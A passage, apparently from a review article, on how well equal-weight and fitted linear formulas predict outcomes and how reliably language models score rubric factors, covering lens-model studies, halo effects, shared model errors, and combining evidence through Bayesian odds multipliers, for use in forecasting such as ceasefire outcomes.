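Wainer's method is to give every factor the right sign, drop the doubtful ones, standardise the rest and add them up. It can work with only two factors. In one of Dawes's studies, how often couples made love minus how often they argued correlated 0.40 with their happiness, though neither frequency alone was significantly related to it.

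Giving a factor the wrong sign lowers validity far more than giving it the wrong weight. In the three-factor example, reversing the weakest factor lowers the validity from 0.41 to 0.32, and reversing the strongest lowers it to 0.06. The right sign isn't always obvious. Outside monitors may steady a ceasefire, but if mediators send them mainly to the truces most likely to collapse, their presence could be correlated with failure. A designer who can't tell which sign a factor should have should leave it out.

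Equal weights also do badly when one factor is much better than the rest. If two factors have validities of 0.5 and 0.2 and correlate 0.3, their equal-weight sum has a validity of 0.43, so the forecaster would do better to use the first alone. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines how often this changes the conclusion about whether a second hiring test is worth adding. One factor was also dominant in a 1976 study by Robert Libby, in which bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly. Dawes singled out that ratio after the outcomes were known, so a banker choosing one ratio in advance might have done less well.

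Adding scores also works poorly for events that require several conditions at once. A truce may hold only if both governments want it and both control their troops. If a rubric scores each condition from 0 to 5, a case with 5 for willingness and 0 for control totals 5 and outranks a case with 2 for each, although the first truce has no chance. Dawes argued that measurement error reduces this problem by blurring the boundary between success and failure, so that a linear model fits fairly well. That helps with noisy test scores, but not when a condition is clearly missing.

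Finally, a forecaster with plentiful data loses accuracy by ignoring it. For the 861 psychiatric patients, regression reached 0.46, against 0.34 for equal weights on all 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Most of that gap came from including scales that didn't help. Lewis Goldberg, a colleague of Dawes's, had earlier devised a formula that adds three of the scales, subtracts two others and ignores the remaining six. It reached 0.44 without fine weighting, but he needed diagnosed patients to find those five scales.

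More data justifies more complicated formulas only if the patterns last. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a flexible model that has learned a straight-line relationship plus a bend, and then has to predict in a new period or place. If the bend there has only a fraction *a* of its old strength, the flexible model's squared error from the bend is proportional to (1 − *a*)², and a straight-line model's is proportional to *a*². The straight-line model therefore predicts better when *a* is below one half. Both models can fail if the straight-line part changes, which may be what ruined Sanders's table for federal prisoners.

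### The model of the judge

A designer with no record of outcomes can still estimate weights from an expert's judgments. The expert judges a few hundred cases, a regression finds the weights that best reproduce those judgments, and the resulting formula replaces the expert. Psychologists called this bootstrapping, which is different from the statistical resampling method of the same name.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained why a model of a judge might predict better than the judge. A clinician, he wrote, "has his days", and boredom, fatigue or illness leads him to judge the same case differently on different occasions. A formula fitted to his judgments keeps his general policy and drops those fluctuations. Goldberg tested this on the ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had given to the 861 patients. He built a model of each psychologist without using any of the diagnoses,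 and 25 of the 29 models were more valid than the psychologist they copied. When he built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more valid than the psychologist.

He analysed the result with the lens model equation, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of a judge who sees the world only through imperfect clues:

validity of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

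| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | All 29 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcome | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| G | Correlation between the judge's formula and the best formula | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rs | How closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own formula | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | Correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
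| Judge's validity | Result of the equation | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's validity | G × Re | 0.31 | 0.33 |

For the typical psychologist, the first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second part adds a little under 0.05. A model of the psychologist follows its formula perfectly, so Rs becomes 1, the first part rises to 0.31 and the second part falls to zero. The model gains 0.07 by removing inconsistency but loses almost 0.05 of real knowledge that didn't fit a linear formula, for a net gain of about 0.02.

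The last column shows another way to reduce inconsistency. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, and the average had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. Modelling the average lowered its validity slightly. Averaging cancels much of the noise and keeps the knowledge that a linear formula would discard. Its drawback in 1970 was that 29 psychologists had to rate every patient.

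Later studies mostly agree that modelling judges brings small gains. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, found that it improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. The loan officers seemed to be an exception, because Libby found that they slightly outperformed their models. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data, correcting for the skewed distributions of the ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. Armstrong (2001) is less enthusiastic in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describing the models' predictions as similar to the experts' in many studies, though three studies found that the method improved companies' production decisions.

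The largest collection of evidence is *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. (The published 2008 version covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) On average, judges had a validity of 0.55 and a consistency, Rs, of 0.80. Models of the judges would have had a validity of 0.64, but this figure is probably a little high because it is the product of G and Re, not the result of a test on new cases. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews of this kind did not correct for measurement error and may have misjudged how much results differ between studies.

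Karelaia and Hogarth found that models of judges had less of an advantage when people had to work out the values of the factors themselves than when the experimenter supplied them. They also found that experts had more knowledge that the linear formulas missed, with an average C of 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. A forecaster who reads raw documents such as news reports may therefore lose more from a fixed formula than the laboratory studies suggest.

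Dawes and Corrigan's results with random weights complicate Goldberg's explanation. If a model of the judge works because it captures the judge's expertise, it should predict better than a formula with random weights. Across the five data sets, it was clearly better only for the ellipses and clearly worse in two others. So the judge's weights added little. The judge contributed the list of factors and their signs, and equal weights use those just as well.

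### Random weights against hiring experts

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) used simulation to separate consistency from good weighting. Their data came from a consulting firm and covered 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Supervisors later rated the job performance of the people hired.

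Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights. In one simulation, they applied the same weights to all candidates. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate, which made the weighting as inconsistent as positive weights allow. They ran each simulation 10,000 times.

| Validity of the overall rating | Financial firm, 231 candidates | Food retailer, 195 candidates | Food retailer, 421 candidates |
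|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression weights, fitted to the same candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Erratic weighting cut the validity of random weights by about half in all three samples. At the food retailer, the psychologists did about as well as the erratic formula. At the financial firm, they did clearly better than the erratic formula and almost as well as a consistent one.

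The bottom row overstates how well regression predicts, because Yu and Kuncel tested the weights on the same candidates they used to fit them. A standard correction for overfitting lowers the three figures to about 0.14, 0.33 and 0.25, which leaves regression and equal weights roughly level. Consistency therefore mattered much more than good weights, at least at the retailer.

Part of that inconsistency came from differences between psychologists. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each sample, and each saw too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to analyse each psychologist separately. If some were more generous than others, the pooled ratings would look inconsistent even if each psychologist was perfectly consistent. Using a single language model to rate every case removes that source of noise, even without a rubric.

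### How much inconsistency a language model has to remove

Goldberg's psychologists had a consistency (Rs) of 0.77, so a model of one of them could remove plenty of noise. *Noise and SJT* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) links Rs to "occasion noise", a term from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* for variation in one person's judgments of the same case. However, a judge who uses the factors in a steady but non-linear way will also score below 1, so Rs doesn't measure noise alone. Researchers can separate the two effects only with repeated judgments of identical cases. They seldom get many of these from busy professionals, but a language model can supply as many as they like.

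*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a model scores the same input. The researchers, who work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, wrote 10,800 artificial profiles of French software developers and 16 project descriptions, covering every combination of the attributes they wanted to study. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive model that Google has since superseded, scored the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairings three times on a ten-point scale. Its score differed between runs for only 2.48% of the pairings, and never by more than one point.

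The team could easily collect enough repeated scores to build a very detailed model of the judge. A regression on the profile attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores, which makes Rs about 0.95. A more flexible method that could pick up interactions between attributes explained 93%. So the language model scored candidates almost as if it were applying a weighted sum, though nobody had given it one.

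In the regression, too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform by 1.2, and having skills far from the ones requested by 0.7. Female and Arabic-sounding names made almost no difference on average, but the weights on other attributes shifted slightly with the name. Candidates lost points for asking for either more or less than the client's daily rate, and the model's explanations described a low rate as a possible sign of inexperience. A designer who tried to copy the model's judgment but assumed that a lower rate is always better would have given this factor the wrong sign for rates below the client's. The candidates were artificial, so there were no outcomes to compare with the scores, and the study measures the scores' consistency but not their validity.

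If Rs is 0.95, a model of the language model can improve on its validity by about 5% at most, compared with 25% for the average human judge in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. The language model would then miss most of the gain that humans get from fixed rules. The three runs almost always agreed, so the few points of variation that the weighted sum left unexplained were mostly not noise.

Forecasts will probably vary more between runs than the scores in the hiring study, where every run read the same tidy profile. A forecasting agent runs its own searches, so two runs on the same question may read different articles and start from different base rates. A fixed rule for combining factors doesn't remove this variation, because it turns different evidence into different probabilities. Rerunning an identical prompt also can't reveal inconsistency between ranking and scoring. Hoffmann and colleagues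 found that the model relied more on skills and on social and demographic attributes when it ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time.

Averaging several runs reduces noise from both searching and weighing the evidence. Suppose a model's probabilities for one question vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the variation is unrelated to the outcome. The expected Brier score of a single run is then the score of the average forecast plus σ². Averaging m independent runs reduces the σ² penalty to σ²/m. If σ is 5 percentage points, noise adds 0.0025 to a single run's expected score. If σ is 10 points, it adds 0.01, which is close to the 0.0117 by which AuditForecast beat a holistic agent on Polymarket questions. xAI's eight runs per question would remove seven eighths of the penalty, but not errors that every run shares. Averaging different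 models, as Goldberg averaged different psychologists, can cancel some of those shared errors, provided the models don't all make them.

An average of several holistic forecasts is harder for a rubric to beat than a single one. In the narrower experiment by Cao and colleagues, the fixed formula improved the Brier score by 0.0051 over an agent that chose the final probability itself. Run-to-run variation of about 7 percentage points in the agent's choice would be enough to produce a gap that large. If that was the cause, averaging several of the agent's answers would have closed most of the gap without a formula.

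## How well language models score individual factors

A fixed rule for combining factors carries any mistake in the scores into the forecast. The clerk in Sarbin's study of Minnesota students only had to copy a school rank and a test score into an equation, but a language model using a ceasefire rubric has to read dozens of reports and decide whether the armed groups outside the agreement deserve a 1 or a 2.

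Random scoring errors lower a factor's validity by a predictable amount. If a factor's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between cases, then:

validity of the actual scores = validity of error-free scores × √reliability

If a model scores with a reliability of 0.6 on each of the three earlier factors, their validities fall from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.31, 0.23 and 0.15. The validity of their equal-weight sum falls from 0.41 to 0.35, a loss about twice as large as the loss from using equal weights instead of the best ones.

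### Writing criteria and choosing scales

The most detailed evidence from forecasting comes from Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. They had a language model look for 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, in the rationales that people wrote for their forecasts. Each pattern has a name, a description of a sentence or two, and a hypothesis, fixed in advance, about whether it goes with accurate or inaccurate forecasts. For example, a rationale shows "Inside View" if the forecaster analyses only the current question and ignores past events. The model scores each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence, without keyword lists or worked examples.

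The middle grade carried a little information. When Karvetski and colleagues merged the 1s and 2s, the correlation between the combined scores and forecast accuracy fell from 0.19 to between 0.16 and 0.17. Coarser scales suit factors that someone could check against a record. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, used yes-or-no scores for precise items in technical answers and graded scales for matters of interpretation.

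The labels on a scale can change the scores. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) asked 11 open models to rate symptoms from interview transcripts. When the answers were the letters A to D, reversing their order so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of people that a model flagged for depression by a median of 21 percentage points. The models also ranked people better with numerals than with letters. A randomly chosen person with depression outscored one without it 78% of the time with numerals, against 71% with letters.

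A designer must also decide whether to request all the scores at once. Karvetski and colleagues did so, at a cost of about $400 for 55,463 rationales, because separate requests would have meant 3.3 million calls. They then rescored 500 of the rationales with a separate request for each pattern. GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model they used for most of the work, gave the same score as before only 59.6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did 75.0% of the time. By comparison, shuffling the order of the patterns within one request left 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged.

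Some scores were plainly wrong when GPT-4o scored each pattern separately. It gave the top score for "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" to 497 of the 500 rationales, although in joint scoring it had found the opposite pattern in nearly every rationale. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that descriptions of related patterns help a model tell them apart. A model that sees only one description may find a match too easily.

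Other researchers prefer separate requests to limit halo effects, in which an overall impression affects the score on each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both methods in September 2026 with three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and reached the same main conclusions with each method. The collapse of GPT-4o's separate scores may therefore be specific to older models or to criteria that overlap as much as these 60 do.

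### What 55,463 explanations revealed

The rationales came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. Half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer. GPT-4o read the question, the forecaster's probability and the rationale, then scored all 60 patterns.

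The team measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous 11 forecasters, to account for differences in question difficulty. They dropped ten patterns that rarely occurred and fitted weights to the other 50 with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been used for testing. Fitted weights were a reasonable choice with this many cases.

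Nineteen patterns kept a nonzero weight. Agreement between the rationale and the probability had the largest positive weight. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight, followed by confirmation bias. The weights of overlapping patterns are hard to interpret individually. For example, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive weight, although it resembles extreme confidence.

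The weighted scores correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.06 for older text-analysis programs, which mostly count types of words. The team also averaged the scores of each person who had written at least ten rationales in a season, and fitted new weights to these averages. The newly weighted averages correlated 0.51 with people's accuracy over the season, compared with 0.39 for the older programs.

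A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, but luck limits how well anything can predict the accuracy of one forecast, so the forecaster's own record is a fairer comparison. In a test across seasons, the pattern scores correlated 0.16 with the accuracy of single forecasts, and the forecaster's accuracy in the previous season correlated 0.13. Past accuracy better predicted accuracy over a whole season, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55 for the pattern scores. The scores are therefore most useful for judging someone who has no record yet.

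GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. To test whether this explained the result, Karvetski and colleagues applied the original weights to 42,809 rationales from another study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so memorized outcomes can't explain most of the original result.

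A low score was much more informative than a high one. When the team sorted the forecasts by score into nine equal groups, those in the bottom group were worse than the crowd by 0.13 Brier points on average, and those in the third group from the bottom by 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth, and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth. An editor could use the scores to reject weak forecasts but hardly to choose the best of the good ones. For the same reason, keeping only the highest-scoring forecasts on a question did little to improve the crowd's median, which weak outliers barely affect.

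When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, its scores for individual patterns correlated 0.65 with GPT-4o's. The two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present at all, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed closely on concrete patterns, such as whether the forecaster cited a poll, and only slightly on some others. Replacing GPT-4o's scores with Gemini's changed the correlations with accuracy to 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. Averaging the two models' scores gave 0.19 and 0.55, almost no improvement on the better model in each case.

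### How the scores compared with human ratings

During the tournament's last season, other participants rated the usefulness of some rationales on a five-point scale, guided by a checklist of good forecasting habits. For 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated 0.07 with forecast accuracy. The pattern scores, using weights from earlier seasons, correlated 0.23 with accuracy.

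The raters did poorly largely because they favored longer rationales. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated 0.62 with its rating but −0.03 with the forecast's accuracy. The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the strongest predictor of inaccuracy in the data, and they often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.24).

The comparison favors the model, however, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and the human raters did not. The pattern with the largest weight, agreement between rationale and probability, can't be scored without that probability. Human ratings did better in the 2025 data, where readers' ratings of a rationale's helpfulness correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly more than the model's 0.16. The model was better at judging forecasters in both data sets, by 0.50 to 0.40 in the tournament and 0.46 to 0.33 in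 2025, although the tournament gap is based on only 141 people (p = 0.097).

In all of this work, GPT-4o only graded explanations of forecasts that people had already made. The patterns describe how a person reasoned, while the factors in a ceasefire rubric describe the world, such as whether monitors are on the ground. Even all 60 scores for a rationale would not give a probability that the ceasefire will hold. The correlations also don't show that the patterns cause accuracy, because good forecasters may write better explanations. The study does show that a model can read short, messy text for vague qualities and produce scores that relate to real outcomes, which a rubric forecast also requires.

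### Itemised scores against overall judgments

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared itemised and overall scoring directly, though on written work rather than forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each answer on a detailed rubric written by legal experts. For others, the lawyer compared two answers at a time and picked the better one.

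Lawyers recovered the intended order far more often when they picked the better of two answers than when they scored answers with a rubric. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the three levels by the lawyers' pooled judgments and correlated that ranking with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.908 for paired choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of three cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so these averages exaggerate the gap. In individual judgments, the lawyers favoured the better answer 66.9% of the time with paired choices and 54.2% with rubrics, compared with 50% for guessing. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a paired choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

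Part of the advantage came from length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker answers so that the longer answer in each of those pairs became the shorter one, and estimated that about 66% of the paired choices' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that applies to the whole data set, paired choices would favour the better answer about 56% of the time without the effect of length, which is close to the rubric's result. The preference for longer answers is not purely a bias, though, since a legal answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer.

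About three quarters of the comparisons on single rubric criteria were ties, which suggests that most criteria didn't measure what separated the answers. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, deductions for errors cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned, and removing the deductions improved its results substantially. All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested did better with paired choices than with rubrics.

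In JudgmentBench, the lawyers moved from itemised to overall judgment and also from rating one answer to comparing two, so its results can't show which change helped. Forecasters usually have one case, such as a current ceasefire, and would need a past one to compare it with.

Dev and colleagues avoided this problem by having models grade one answer at a time, using several methods. In the simplest, the model received the whole rubric in a single request and gave one grade. In the others, the model broke the rubric into parts. For essays and for chatbots' replies to harmful requests, the parts were sub-criteria with weights fitted to 85 invented examples. For technical biology tasks, the model judged each required item yes or no in a separate request, and a program added up the results. The table shows how far the strongest and weakest models' grades were from the experts' grades on average,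 as a percentage of the scale.

| Graded material | Model | Whole rubric, one grade | Rubric in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| School essays | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Replies to harmful requests | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| Biology answers | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Biology answers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |
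| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Records of AI agents ordering DNA | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0% | 8.1% |

The single request was usually more accurate than taking one item at a time. The exception was the biology answers, which used lists of up to 22 items. All three smaller models did better there when they took one item at a time, although the margins of error often overlapped. Dev and colleagues' headline result, that the single request reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, is less relevant because it compares their models with older or smaller ones given the same simple prompt. The reduction therefore mostly reflects the use of better models. They tested no reasoning models, and their newest models date from 2025.

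Researchers have studied this question longest in essay grading. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested open models on three collections of student essays and measured their agreement with human graders using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, reached 0.60 on the collection with one overall score, 0.41 on the one with three separate traits and 0.32 on the one with six. The essays, scales and graders also differed between collections, so the drop can't be attributed only to scoring traits separately.

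Comparing prompts within each collection is cleaner. Giving Llama a full description of every grade raised its agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered its agreement on the six traits from 0.32 to 0.24. A bare list of trait names worked better for the traits. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of many traits interfere with one another, which would also explain why splitting up long lists helped RAND's smaller models.

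### Halo effects

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, when he noticed that people who rated others on several qualities gave ratings that were too similar to each other. In a rubric, the halo effect makes the factor scores more redundant. If it raised the average correlation among the three example factors from 0.3 to 0.8 without changing their validities, the validity of their sum would fall from 0.41 to 0.32, below the 0.4 of the best factor alone.

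Language models show signs of the same effect. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) used 140 essays, most of them by Asian learners of English, and reference scores from 12 consistent human raters. When they asked GPT-4.1 to rate the complexity of an essay's language, its scores correlated 0.85 with the reference scores for complexity. When they asked only for an overall score, that score correlated 0.93 with the same reference scores. For the writer's willingness to communicate, the correlation was 0.34 when GPT-4.1 rated it directly and 0.91 when it gave only an overall score. Llama 3.1 70B, however, rated complexity better when asked about it directly.

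The human reference scores probably show a halo effect too. The raters gave an overall score before scoring the traits, and their overall scores correlated at least 0.98 with the trait scores that Bannò and colleagues examined most closely. Some of that overlap is real, because good writers tend to be good at most aspects of writing. To separate the real overlap from the halo effect, Bannò and colleagues tested whether a grader could tell which traits were unusually weak or strong for that particular writer. GPT-4.1 was slightly better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses and slightly worse at finding strengths, and the average of two human raters beat every model. The models do detect differences specific to each trait, but only to a small extent.

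Consistency between items is therefore poor evidence that a model has scored them well. Lin's study treated each combination of a model, a prompt and a scoring method as one rater, for a total of 880. Most raters scored the eight depression symptoms very consistently, but this consistency was unrelated to how well they identified people with depression (correlation 0.02). A model can base all eight scores on one impression, whether that impression is right or wrong. When the answers were numerals, asking for one overall rating worked as well as adding up the eight symptom scores.

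In the ceasefire case, a model that already expects the truce to collapse may mark down every factor. The formula would then add up scores that look like independent evidence but all reflect the model's holistic forecast. Scoring each factor in a separate request hides the other scores from the model, but it doesn't remove that expectation if every request includes the same news reports. Giving the model only the evidence relevant to one factor should work better, but someone or something would have to sort the evidence first.

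### Errors that models share

Averaging several models' scores cancels errors only if the models make different ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether models make different errors, using 5,003 scoring decisions from seven sets of material with human labels, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. They ran three language models and two "decision models", which are cheaper systems that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

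On every set with graded scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For learners' essays, the average agreement between models was 0.38, and their agreement with the labels was 0.18. Rao and Callison-Burch also examined the most confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The language models repeated its wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been unrelated. More expensive models repeated the errors as well. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model beat the best single model by at most 2.7 percentage points.

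Some of these errors may come from the labels. The human raters had different instructions from the models, and nearly half of the essay labels fell midway between two grades, so Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. Most of the models graded more harshly than the human raters, so rounding up would have made the models look less accurate.

Consistently harsh scoring is a simpler problem than ranking cases in the wrong order. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale, and that five essays were usually enough to reveal this kind of bias. A constant error disappears when a designer standardises each factor, as the equal-weights method requires. It causes problems if she sets cut-offs using human scores and then has a model do the scoring, or if she replaces one model with another.

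In Lin's results, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in total depression scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. Two models could rank people almost equally well but flag very different numbers of them, in one case 24 in 100 against 80 in 100. Resetting each rater's threshold with 40 labelled interviews raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% of people to 20%. The remaining disagreement was about who was more depressed than whom, which moving a threshold can't change. Even when every rater had to flag the same number of people, the raters differed more from the patients' own questionnaire answers (24% of people) than from one another (18%), which suggests that they shared errors.

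### Agreement with raters and accuracy about events

Most studies of model scoring measure whether a model agrees with expert graders. A model that copied its graders perfectly would be only as valid as they are, because it would repeat their mistakes. Karvetski and colleagues could predict human ratings of forecasting rationales from the reasoning patterns and length of the text, with a correlation of 0.74, but the human ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy. A developer who tuned a scorer to match those ratings would have taught it to reward long explanations. The pattern scores that predicted accuracy best had a correlation of only 0.17 with the human ratings.

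Agreement with people is still the right test for a factor that has a true value. For example, a careful researcher can check the model's answer about whether monitors are on the ground against the record. No record shows whether a government is sincere, so the most a designer can do is have the model score sincerity for past ceasefires, using only documents from before each outcome, and see whether the scores separate the truces that held from those that collapsed. For an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.3 at the 5% significance level, she needs about 85 ceasefires. For a validity of 0.2, she needs about 195.

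## Turning factor scores into a probability

Once a model has scored the factors, a rule has to turn the scores into a probability. Burgess could use a table, because he knew how often past prisoners with the same total had violated parole. Most political questions have too few past cases for that. Several recent forecasting systems use Bayes' rule instead, which needs only a starting probability and an estimate of how strongly each piece of evidence favours the event.

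### Odds and multipliers

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(event given E) = P(E given event) × P(event) / P(E)

The same formula with "no event" in place of "event" gives the probability that the event won't happen. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E), which is hard to estimate, and leaves:

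odds after E = odds before E × [P(E given event) / P(E given no event)]

The fraction in brackets is the odds multiplier. If both armies had pulled back in 60% of past truces that held and 30% of those that collapsed, a pullback would multiply the odds of a truce holding by 2.

Suppose 20% of comparable ceasefires lasted 90 days. In the current case both armies have pulled back (multiplier 2), both governments report progress (1.5), and one armed group has stayed outside the agreement (0.8). The odds become 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the probability is 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5%.

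Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent given the outcome. Among truces that held, governments must have reported progress equally often with and without a pullback, and the same must be true among truces that collapsed. The two factors can still be correlated across all truces, since both may be more common in the ones that hold. The assumption fails if something else links them, such as a shared source. If the only progress the governments report is the pullback itself, the second factor repeats the first. Dropping the second gives odds of 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, or a probability of 28.6%, so counting the same news twice added about nine percentage points.

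Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum in which each factor's weight is the log of its multiplier. The result is a linear formula like those Dawes studied. His sums only ranked cases, but this one starts from the base rate, so its total can be converted into a probability.

A designer might prefer to add percentage points. Starting from 20%, the three multipliers applied separately move the forecast by +13.3, +7.3 and −3.3 points. Adding those gives 37.3%, almost the same answer as before. But the same points can give a poor estimate for a question with a different base rate.

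| Base rate | Adding 17.3 points | Multiplying the odds by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.3% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 37.3% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 107.3% | 95.6% |

### Evidence that overlaps

The ceasefire example treats the second factor as either wholly new or a pure repeat, but most overlap is partial. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much weight partly overlapping reports should get. In their setup, a hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Every report is right 65% of the time, so a single report multiplies the odds by 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. The last column below applies their weights to the ceasefire base rate of 20%, for one source whose three reports all favour the event.

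| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Forecast from a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 independent reports | 61.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 41.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 35.5% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 31.7% |

Even mild overlap removes most of the value of the second and third reports. At a correlation of 0.3, the two together add only as much information as 0.7 of an independent report, compared with two if all three reports were uncorrelated.

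Shao and colleagues gave four language models 2,976 such puzzles, with all the probabilities stated in the prompt, and compared the answers with the exact ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. At a correlation of 0.3, they gave an agreeing source weights of 1.700 and 1.702, and the correct weight was 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the source a weight of 2.6 and treated three exact copies as nearly three separate reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the base rate. Haiku and Luna answered without extended reasoning and the other two used a little, so the gap may be due as much to reasoning as to model size.

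Telling the model to use only the earliest report from each source worsened the expected Brier score of Opus and Sol by 0.044 when the reports were independent, because both followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The instruction improved Haiku's score by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened it by about as much when they were independent. Among the fixed rules that Shao and colleagues tested, counting each source's majority verdict once was a better compromise. It worsened the expected score by at most 0.019, compared with 0.045 for using the earliest report and 0.030 for counting every report, and its loss was the smallest of the three at both intermediate correlations.

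Forecasters outside the laboratory don't know how correlated their pieces of evidence are. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount a message repeated word for word. But three agents that share a search corpus or an upstream tool can send differently worded messages that together carry little more information than one.

### AuditForecast's three stages

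AuditForecast (Cao et al., September 2026) builds the multiplication rule into an agent's instructions. In the first stage, the agent reads briefly about the question and decides whether a standard quantitative model fits it. If one does, the agent commits to that model before searching for the inputs it needs, such as a share price and its volatility, and code does the arithmetic. If no model fits, the agent estimates the base probability by judgment.

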